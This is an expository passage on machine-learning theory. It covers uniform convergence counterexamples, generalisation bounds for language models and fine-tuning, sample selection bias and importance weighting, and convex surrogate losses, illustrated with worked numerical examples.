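Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of norm could fix this, and built examples where no norm can. They considered the most favourable form of uniform convergence, which discards a fraction δ of all possible samples and keeps only the models that training produces on the rest. It then takes the largest difference between population and empirical risk over those models and those samples. Any uniform convergence bound must be at least this large.

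Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n, drawn from a Gaussian with a total variance of 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights for every training example. The classifier is right when its score, multiplied by the true label, is positive:

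| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0 | about 4, right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The noise in a fresh example is nearly perpendicular to everything stored in the weights, so it barely affects the classifier's output. But the weights contain a copy of the noise from each training example, so that noise strongly affects the output on that example. Reversing the sign of the noise in all n training examples therefore gives a second sample on which the classifier is always wrong.

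Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is as probable as the original. Discarding up to a quarter of all samples breaks up at most half of these pairs, so at least one pair remains. The model trained on one member of that pair has a population risk near zero but an empirical risk of 1 on the other member. A uniform convergence bound must hold for that model on that sample, so even the best such bound is close to 1, although every model under consideration predicts almost perfectly.

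Nagarajan and Kolter found the same with an ordinary neural network. They drew two classes of points, one from each of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although these had the same distribution as a fresh sample.

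The theorem does not rule out purely one-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. It relies on a reversed sample on which the model's error is far higher than its true error, whereas the consistency proof for ERM only had to exclude models whose sample error is far lower than their true error. They add that existing tools are hard to make purely one-sided, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, become nearly vacuous in their examples. The training set-up also limits their result. The published bounds behaved better on MNIST with larger batches, and explicit regularisation such as weight decay might restore uniform convergence. They only conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with tiny, sample-specific wrinkles.

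In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a small error and a good bound. But this classifier differs from the one that training produced, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in this example the bound cannot be transferred to the original. Most of the useful bounds for large networks similarly apply to a simplified version of the trained model.

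### Language models and the next token

Language models add two difficulties. Their training tokens (words or fragments of words) are not independent draws, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) address the first in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* by holding the contexts fixed. For each position in the training text, they consider the expected loss on a fresh next token given the context. The average of these expected losses over all positions is the tokenwise risk. A token's loss minus its expected value given the context has mean zero even when tokens depend on each other, which is enough for a concentration inequality to apply.

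For the second difficulty they smooth the model, mixing its predictions with a small share of uniform guessing so that no token has a probability near zero. They also quantise it, which means rounding each parameter to b bits to shorten the description. Let c be the description length per training token, in natural-log units: roughly b · ln 2 times the number of parameters per token. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the result is

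tokenwise risk ≤ training loss + c · ln V + s · √c + √(2c) + quantisation gap

Here s measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2c) accounts for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding. Finzi and colleagues summarise the bound in three components, which are parameters per token, loss variation, and quantisation error. When a computing budget is split optimally between model size and data, models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, so the first component stays constant. The other two shrink as models grow.

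Their worked estimate assumes a vocabulary of 50,000, for which ln V is about 11, and 3 bits per parameter, for which c is about 1/9. The four terms after the training loss are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log counterpart of a bit). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. The bound of 3.8 nats corresponds to about 45 tokens, and a vacuous bound corresponds to 50,000.

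An older inequality would have made the largest term proportional to √c instead of c. When c is 1/9, the newer bound makes this term three times smaller, ignoring constants, because it accounts for the variation of the loss.

They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because it failed to quantise properly. The guaranteed loss fell with model size, but most of the penalty did not. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, c · ln V and the smoothing term are the same for every size, and the terms that shrink add up to a fraction of a nat.

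The argument that the whole penalty vanishes with scale depends on a different measure of description length. This measure uses the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss to estimate how much information the model absorbs in training. By this estimate, information grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the amount per token falls with scale. For models of Pythia's size, the estimate is larger than the plain parameter count, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to fall below that count between 20 and 30 billion parameters. This argument is weaker than the theorem because one of the quantities in the calculation is only an estimate.

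The guarantee applies to the smoothed, quantised model in contexts taken from its own training text. It doesn't cover contexts from new documents or the quality of the text that the model generates. Earlier bounds treated whole documents as the examples, so they did cover new documents. According to Finzi and colleagues, those bounds required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded them.

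### Fine-tuning in under a kilobyte

Fine-tuning is easier to bound than pretraining because the starting model can be part of the code, so only the change to it needs describing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to training in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks its answers and assigns rewards. The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

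The model's answers are random, which adds a second source of chance beyond the draw of tasks. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with a standard trick. At each step, draw a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the model's score for that token, and output the token with the highest sum. This produces tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the answer is now a fixed function of the task, the random numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound weighted by description length then apply as before. For n tasks, k answers per task and rewards in a range of width Δ, every model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

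expected reward ≥ average reward − Δ · (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The bound is a lower limit because the reward is maximised. The term 2 · ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. With 64 answers per task, the randomness of the answers increases the penalty by only an eighth.

The remaining steps make C small without losing what the model has learned. First, a "teacher" is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using a standard adapter (a set of small added matrices) and ignoring description length. Next, a "student" is made from a copy of the base model with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network. The student writes answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which provide much more information than one reward per answer. Finally, the student's 3,984 numbers are rounded to five levels and encoded.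 The search can use a large model because only the small one counts towards C.

| Domain | Training tasks | Description, in bits | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column follows from the formula with δ = 0.05, plus about 2 points because Zhu and colleagues scored the student on a random 4,096 of the tasks. It agrees with their report that the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The guarantees are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they certify that the student learned something in training that carries over to new tasks from the same source.

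Training the small student directly on rewards, with no teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average, and a standard adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely it was rounded. The guarantee covers the compressed student but not the teacher, which is the better model. The student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and outside SQL it loses 6 to 11 points, on top of the penalty.

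I would add to the paper's conditions that the base model must be fixed independently of the training tasks, as the proof assumes. The mathematics set includes public olympiad problems. If Qwen's pretraining data contained some of these tasks, the code was not fixed independently of the sample, and the guarantee would not strictly follow.

### Certifying the model as trained

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to bound a network without altering it. Let f be the network of interest and h a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own. Wherever f is wrong and h is right, the two must disagree, so

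R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

Estimating the disagreement takes only unlabelled data that neither model trained on. The network f can be of any kind, since the bound has no term for its complexity.

For a CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.8%, a compressed surrogate gave an error bound of 35% and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave one of 28%. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 10^21 percent. For a smaller MNIST network with a test error of 0.5%, the two surrog
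ates gave bounds of 3.5% and 4.8%.

Much of the slack on CIFAR10 comes from the surrogates being worse than the network they stand for. The compressed one had a test error of 15%, so it had to disagree with the network on at least 9% of images, and the bound counts every disagreement as the network's error, even where the surrogate is wrong. The surrogate's own guarantee was 20%, and disagreement added the other 15 points. The surrogates were also pretrained. Bazinet and colleagues trained the compressed one on half of the training images at that stage and computed its bound on images they hadn't used. Only a later adjustment of about 30 bytes counted towards C, and it barely improved the model, if at all, so this bound works largely as a test on held-out images.

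Someone with held-out labels might still want a complexity bound to help explain why a model generalises. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound a frozen language model's loss on held-out text by counting the active features in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal states into a small number of components. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the same text would give a tighter bound, but defend theirs as a way to link generalisation to the model's internal structure. A non-vacuous bound isn't enough to establish that link.

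Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report error bounds of 30 to 56% for 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet. They divide the space of images into regions and count the training images in each. However, the penalty in their computable bound depends on the regions and counts, not on the model. With their baseline regions, it is about 37 percentage points for most of the networks.

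The memorising classifier is a counterexample to this theorem. It makes no training errors, so the theorem would guarantee it an error rate of at most about 37%, but it would misclassify almost every fresh image from 1,000 categories. The proof goes wrong when it fixes the learned model and then treats the sample's draws as still independent, which is valid only for a model chosen before the sample is drawn.

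### The distribution and the loss in the bound

All the sound bounds above compare an average over a sample with the expected value under the distribution that produced the sample. Their penalties contain n, δ and some measure of complexity, but nothing about the distribution Q on which people will use the model or the outcome z they care about. In the papaya example, even a perfect bound would account only for the 3 points of sampling gap.

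The loss in the bound can differ from the training loss. Zhu and colleagues trained their SQL model with three levels of reward, for right, wrong and malformed queries, and then bounded its accuracy. But the loss in the bound must be computable on the sample. Their guarantee for programming covers passing the unit tests supplied with each task, so a program that passes the tests but fails in use counts as a success.

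Zhu and colleagues also state that their guarantees fail under a change of domain unless labelled tasks from the new domain are available. A similar problem can arise within a single domain, because their 2.5 million SQL tasks concern only 16,583 databases. Counting every task as a separate draw is reasonable if the model will answer new questions about the same databases. If it will be used on new databases, the number of independent draws is closer to the number of databases, and replacing 2.5 million with 16,583 raises the penalty from 6 points to more than 40.

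## Samples collected in a biased way

If the process that records examples favours some cases over others, the sample's distribution P differs from the population the collector had in mind.

Suppose half of a town's households spend 10 a week on fruit and half spend 20. A researcher surveys the town to estimate the single number that best predicts a household's spending under squared loss, which is the mean, 15. But 80% of the low spenders answer the survey and only 20% of the high spenders do. Low spenders then make up 80% of the answers, so as the survey grows, ERM converges to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 instead of 15.

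The mistake can't be detected from the answers alone, because among respondents, predicting 12 has a mean squared error of 16, while predicting 15 has an error of 25. Across the whole town, predicting 15 has the lower error, at 25 compared with 34 for predicting 12.

To describe this in general, let Q be the population distribution, and let S be 1 if the process records a case and 0 if it does not. The recorded examples then have the density

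p(x, y) = q(x, y) · Pr(S = 1 | x, y) / Pr(S = 1)

Zadrozny (2004) points out in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* that a learner that sees only these examples minimises E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y) | S = 1] instead of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The difference between the two is a distribution gap, and the harm it does depends on what influences S and on which models the class contains.

### When selection does no harm

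Suppose every household under 40 spends 10 and every older household spends 20. A model that uses age learns both numbers correctly from the respondents, even though they include four times as many young households as old ones. The constant prediction went wrong because the best single number for both groups depends on their relative sizes, which the survey changed.

Selection is harmless in large samples if two conditions hold. First, the chance of selection must depend only on the inputs, so that Pr(S = 1 | x, y) = Pr(S = 1 | x). The outcomes recorded at any given x then have the same distribution as in the population, a situation known as covariate shift. Second, the model class must contain the true conditional mean (for squared loss) or the true conditional probabilities (for cross-entropy). That model is then the best at every x, so it stays the best however often each x is sampled,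 as long as every x has some chance of being selected.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that if the model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically the best choice among its weighted versions. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to finite samples and showed that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their bound on the excess risk in the target population is of order Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the sample and the target, which measure how much information a typical case provides about the parameters. For a line through the origin, the trace is the mean squared input in the target divided by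 the mean squared input in the sample. If the target inputs are twice as large as the sample inputs, the excess risk is four times as high, but it still falls to zero as n grows.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models come close to satisfying the second condition because they can represent almost any relation. That may be true, but their theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which doesn't hold for a network that can fit its data in many different ways.

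Zadrozny tested several methods on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. For logistic regression, the harm from the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes the inputs are independent of each other given the label, got worse with more biased data. That assumption is false for census records, so more examples brought it closer to the wrong target. Support vector machines that tolerate some training errors improved with more data but kept a constant disadvantage. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had predicted that the bias would harm them.

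In large samples, this kind of selection does not affect logistic regression if the logistic curve has the right shape, as Shimodaira's result requires. If the true relation has another shape, the fitted curve is the same sort of compromise as the constant prediction. Zadrozny's classification of logistic regression as unaffected is therefore too broad.

### Weights and what they cost

If the class is too simple, the researcher can restore the right compromise by weighting the examples. Importance-weighted ERM minimises

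(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = Pr(S = 1) / Pr(S = 1 | x)

When selection depends only on x, multiplying the density p by w gives q, so the expected value of the weighted average loss is the population's expected loss. The numerator of w is the same for every example, so it can be dropped without changing which model is chosen. For the town, with age standing in for spending, the weights are then 1/0.8 = 1.25 for low answers and 1/0.2 = 5 for high ones. In 100 answers, the 80 low ones have a total weight of 100, as do the 20 high ones, so the weighted mean is 15.

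Weighting costs precision, because a few answers now count for a lot. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which for these 100 answers is 200² / (80 × 1.25² + 20 × 5²) = 64. The weighted survey estimates the town's mean about as precisely as 64 answers from a random sample would. If only 2% of the high spenders replied, the effective size would drop below 10 per 100 answers.

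Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove a bound on excess risk that is proportional to the largest value of q/p. That value is 2.5 for the town, so matching the bound for a random sample requires 6.25 times as much data. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual loss of precision in the example is much smaller.

They also removed ImageNet training images unevenly across 33 broad categories, such as birds, and trained a linear classifier on features from an existing network. The classifier's five best guesses missed the right label for 13.0% of test images without weighting and 12.0% with it. Training on the full, unbiased set reduced this to 10.2%, though part of that advantage comes from having more images. Weighting helped less when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network.

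Weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. If high spenders never answered, every answer in the survey would be 10, and so would every weighted average. To estimate the selection probabilities, Zadrozny suggests training a second model to predict S. This requires the inputs of unrecorded cases but not their outcomes. A hospital, for example, has these inputs in its records of patients who did not receive a treatment. According to *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014), reweighting still has large estimation errors on finite samples when the selection is strong.

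Weights can matter for testing even where they are unnecessary for training. A model can be the best possible at every x and still have a higher error rate on some kinds of case than on others, so its average score depends on the mix of cases in the test sample. Zadrozny illustrates this with donations to a charity. The average gift was 15.62, and estimates from samples that included richer donors three times as often as poorer ones were consistently too high. Over 1,000 repeated selections, the weighted estimates averaged 15.62, with slightly more spread.

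### Weights in networks that fit every example

A straight line cannot fit a curve everywhere, so importance weights influence where its errors fall. A network that classifies every training example correctly has no such errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR10, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data.

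On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some noise, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The likely explanation comes from a theorem about linear classifiers. When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy can always lower the loss by scaling up the parameters. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how much weight each one has in the loss.

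Byrd and Lipton's other results fit this account. A penalty on large parameters, which stops the growth, restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, does not stop the growth and restored none of the influence. Removing examples from one class also had a clear effect, because it changes the training set itself. The penalty is an awkward remedy because the weights' influence then depends on the penalty's strength, which nobody has a principled way to set.

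Weights arguably ought to have no effect on correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, because the labels are in little doubt and so a flexible network satisfies both conditions for harmless selection. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels. With that much label noise and a weight ratio above 19 to 1, the rule that minimises the weighted population risk assigns every picture to the heavier class. The networks did not do this, and the weights still made little difference.

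Practitioners seldom train for so long, however. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton also tested, for three or four passes, whereas the most extreme weightings took more than 100 to settle down. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theory of the effect based on margins and the path of gradient descent. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), which summarises the later work, weights can still affect generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps, both through the margin and by balancing the two distributions. So weights can work in a network, but anyone relying on them should check that they still have an effect at the end of training.

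### When the outcome affects selection

Now suppose that half the households of every age spend 10 and half spend 20, and that spending determines who answers. Respondents of every age then spend 12 on average. A model that uses age predicts 12 for everyone, and weighting the answers by age does not change this. If the researcher knew from shop records that half the town are high spenders, they could weight the answers by spending and recover the true average of 15. Without such outside information, the researcher can only make assumptions about how selection works.

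Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that he published in 1979, showed how to do this for linear regression. Let y = βx + u, where u is noise with standard deviation σ. The data include y only if γv + e is positive, where v contains whatever affects selection and e is noise with standard deviation 1. If u and e are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

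E[y | x, v, S = 1] = βx + ρσ · λ(γv)

Here λ is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability, both at γv. It is about 0.2 for a case with a 90% chance of selection, 0.8 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, recorded outcomes at those three selection chances average 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 standard deviations above their true means.

Ordinary regression leaves out the last term, so its effect is included in the coefficients of any inputs correlated with it. Heckman's example is the wages of working women. Having children affects whether a woman takes paid work, so in data on working women it can appear to affect wages even if it doesn't. To correct for this, he estimates each case's chance of selection, computes λ from it, and includes λ in the regression as another input. In data from 1967 on women aged 30 to 44, he found important selection bias in estimates of how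 much women work, but little in estimates of their hourly wage. The exact form of the correction assumes a normal distribution, and the recorded cases alone can't confirm that the unrecorded ones follow it.

### Loans that nobody granted

Lenders face a version of this problem called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, and it trains its next scoring model on those applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain why weights work poorly here. Selection would depend only on recorded inputs if a documented scoring model made every decision, but staff sometimes overrule the model, for instance because of a court judgment that is not among its inputs. Some kinds of applicant also appear only among the rejected, so the training data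 contains no examples of them to weight more heavily.

Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the damage because the lender had approved some loans at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper on consumer micro-loans from the German lender Kreditech, gives figures for such a sample. Of 59,593 applications, the lender accepted 39,579, rejected 18,047 and granted the remaining 1,967 without scoring them. The default rate in this unscored group was 1.7 times that among the accepted, so higher defaults are part of the cost of collecting a representative sample.

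Kozodoi and colleagues found that test sets containing only accepted applicants were misleading about both how well a model performs and which correction method works best. Inferring outcomes for some rejected applicants and adding them to the training data brought modest gains, but correcting the evaluation helped more. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants, using prior beliefs about how often they would default, and scores the model on everyone. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. The improvement depends on reasonable prior beliefs, but leaving out the rejected applicants relies on a worse assumption about them.

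Bail decisions have the same structure, since a court can observe whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. Some defendants have no chance of release, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible. One remedy fills in a bad outcome for cases where judges consistently refuse release. Another, in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), uses the variation in who gets a label that comes from differences between decision-makers. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

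### Ratings from the users who bother

Companies that run language models usually collect user ratings on no more than a few per cent of conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes the standard correction, which groups conversations by topic, computes the share of positive ratings in each, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings. This works if, within a topic, an answer's chance of being rated is unrelated to its quality.

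Dissatisfied users may well be more likely to leave a rating. In an invented example, 90% of answers on a topic are satisfactory, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Only 64% of the ratings will then be positive, and weighting by topic does not change that figure.

Selection also affects training when developers use such signals to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response and guides the language model's further training. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers passive signals, such as whether a user copied the response. Some responses are more likely than others to prompt any action, and a user who copies nothing may still be satisfied. Existing methods address only one of these two problems. Those designed for data without clear negative examples often assume unbiased selection,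 while those that correct for selection need explicit ratings.

### Preparing for selection of unknown strength

Researchers often suspect that selection depends on something unrecorded but can't model that dependence. For example, income, education and disability can all influence who becomes a patient at a particular hospital. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) aims to put an upper bound on how much such factors can affect a model trained there.

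Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, assume a limit on the selection itself and train for the worst case within it. For a chosen number Γ of at least 1, they assume that

1/Γ ≤ Pr(S = 1 | x, y) / Pr(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

Selection may depend on the inputs as strongly as it likes, but among cases with the same inputs, the outcome can raise or lower the chance of selection by at most a factor of Γ. Equivalently, the population probability of each outcome given x is between 1/Γ and Γ times its probability in the sample. The worst population within these limits gives weight Γ to the outcomes on which the model does worst, which make up a share 1/(Γ + 1) of the sample, and weight 1/Γ to the rest. For each x, the model therefore has to minimise

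(1/Γ) · (average loss) + (1 − 1/Γ) · (average of the worst 1/(Γ + 1) of losses)

With Γ = 2, this is half the average loss plus half the average over the worst third. In practice, a second network learns the loss threshold at which the worst share begins for each x, and the two networks train together on a single loss. If the model class is flexible enough, the method doesn't require knowledge of how the inputs are distributed in the population. For a restricted class such as linear models, it also requires importance weights.

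In the town where spending determines who answers, half of all households respond, and high spenders respond at 0.4 times that rate. This corresponds to Γ = 2.5. A researcher who sees 20% high spenders among the answers and assumes this Γ concludes that their true share lies between 8% and 50%. The robust prediction is 15, and these are the mean squared errors:

| True share of high spenders | ERM, predicting 12 | Robust method, predicting 15 |
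|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.8 | 25 |
| 20% (no bias) | 16 | 25 |
| 50% (strongest bias allowed) | 34 | 25 |

The robust prediction is exactly right for this town because the survey's bias happens to be the strongest that Γ allows, in the harmful direction. If the survey had been unbiased, using the robust prediction would have raised the error from 16 to 25.

Sahoo and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. They took records of 19,571 intensive-care patients and resampled the training portion to distort the distribution of lengths of stay. As Γ rose from 2 to 16, error fell on the original population and rose on the distorted one. They also trained models to predict anxiety and depression scores from an online US survey with a response rate of 2 to 10%, and tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Raising Γ lowered the error on the telephone survey at first, but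 raising it too far increased the error again. This test is less reliable than the first because more than half of the people contacted by telephone didn't respond, and the researchers had to estimate the telephone respondents' scores from a different question.

An alternative method, which limits the combined bias from inputs and outcomes, did worse in both studies. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that it protects mainly against errors on the kinds of case that no model predicts well.

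They stopped training early in these experiments because a network that fits every training example has no large losses left to upweight, a problem related to Byrd and Lipton's finding. Choosing Γ is harder, because the biased sample contains no information about how strongly the outcome affected selection. The value has to come from knowledge of how the data were collected, or from a second sample like the telephone survey.

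## Training losses that replace the task loss

Training can miss its target even when the sample is fair and every label is right, because optimisers rarely minimise the loss that users care about. Someone sorting papayas wants few mistakes, but hardly anyone trains a classifier by minimising its error rate. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) restates the known result that finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes on a sample is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case in reasonable time. Gradient methods don't help, because a slight change to a rule usually changes none of its predictions. The error rate is therefore flat almost everywhere, and its gradient doesn't show how to improve the rule.

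Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let the model output a score f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin m = y · f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The common surrogates are convex functions φ of the margin:

Hinge loss: φ(m) = max(0, 1 − m), used in support vector machines

Logistic loss: φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy for two labels

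Exponential loss: φ(m) = e^(−m), used in AdaBoost

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note as a second advantage that the averages of such losses can converge uniformly even over function classes so rich that error rates do not.

### When the replacement is safe

If an input x has label +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, a score s at that input has an expected surrogate loss of p · φ(s) + (1 − p) · φ(−s). Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, the lowest attainable expected loss is higher when s is restricted to zero or the sign of the less likely label. They prove that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative.

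A kink at zero is enough to stop a convex surrogate loss from identifying the more probable label at some inputs. For example, suppose the loss is e^(−2m) for negative margins m and e^(−m) for positive ones. The score that minimises the expected loss is then exactly zero wherever the probability p of the positive label lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so it does not indicate which label is more probable.

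Let R be the error rate and R* the lowest error rate of any function, and let R_φ and R_φ* be the same quantities for the surrogate. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues states that for every model f and every distribution P,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

If φ is calibrated, ψ is increasing and ψ(0) = 0, so the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(t) = φ(0) − H((1 + t)/2), where H(p) is the lowest expected loss at an input whose label is positive with probability p.

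For the hinge loss we can check this directly. Suppose p is above 1/2. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

p · (1 − s) + (1 − p) · (1 + s) = 1 − (2p − 1) · s

The expected hinge loss is lowest at s = 1, and scores outside [−1, 1] do no better. The best score without the right sign is s = 0, with a loss of 1, so getting the sign wrong adds at least 2p − 1 to the expected hinge loss. It adds exactly 2p − 1 to the error rate, because the model is then wrong with probability p instead of 1 − p. Averaging over x shows that the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk, which means ψ(t) = t.

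Other losses give weaker guarantees when the excess surrogate risk is small:

| Loss | ψ(t) | Excess error allowed by an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | t | 1 point |
| Squared hinge | t² | 10 points |
| Logistic | about t²/2 for small t | 14 points |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 14 points |

The losses have different scales, so the comparison is rough. The last column describes the worst case, in which the two labels are almost equally likely at many inputs. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a sharper bound for less ambiguous data. If the more probable label has a probability of at least 90% at every input, the excess error is at most 2.5 times the excess exponential risk, so the bound falls from 14 points to 2.5.

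A calibrated loss comes with a guarantee only for the task loss it was calibrated to. The best hinge score at any input is +1 or −1, which doesn't show how probable the label is, whereas the best logistic score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the positive label. A seller who wants to rank papayas from most to least likely to be tasty needs a score that varies with p. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, prove that a model can have the lowest possible error rate and still order the cases on each side of its threshold as badly as possible. Frank cites an earlier result that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution if a prediction counts as wrong whenever a small change to the input could flip it.

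### When the class is restricted

The inequality holds for every f, but it compares f with the best of all functions. The hinge argument depends on choosing the score at each x separately, which a restricted class of functions may not allow.

Suppose the class contains only the models f(x) = θx, with a single number θ to learn. In 90% of cases x = 1 and the label is +1, and in the other 10% x = 10 and the label is −1. Any positive θ predicts +1 throughout and errs on 10% of cases, while any negative θ errs on 90%. The expected hinge loss is

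0.9 · max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.1 · max(0, 1 + 10θ)

The population risk equals 1 + 0.1θ between θ = −0.1 and θ = 1, and it rises beyond either end. Its minimum is 0.99, at θ = −0.1, compared with 1 at θ = 0. The minimiser has an error rate of 90%. Because this is the minimiser of the population risk, a larger sample only makes ERM more likely to return a θ near −0.1.

Every convex calibrated loss, not just the hinge loss, prefers a negative θ here, because each has a negative slope at zero. Moving θ away from zero changes each score in proportion to x, so the cases at x = 10 pull θ downwards with a strength of 0.1 × 10 = 1, while the cases at x = 1 pull it upwards with a strength of only 0.9. An intercept would let the class separate the two groups, and hinge loss and error could then both reach zero. Without one, the problem is easy to miss from the hinge loss of 0.99 alone, but anyone who also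 computed the training error would notice that it is 90%.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for any convex surrogate loss, the linear rule that minimises the loss can err far more often than the best linear rule, however rarely the best rule errs. In one instance of their construction, 99% of cases lie at x = 0.01 or x = −0.01 and have the label that matches the sign of x. The other 1% lie at x = 1 or x = −1 and have the opposite label. The rule "predict the sign of x" errs on 1% of cases, while the linear rule that minimises the surrogate loss errs on 99%.

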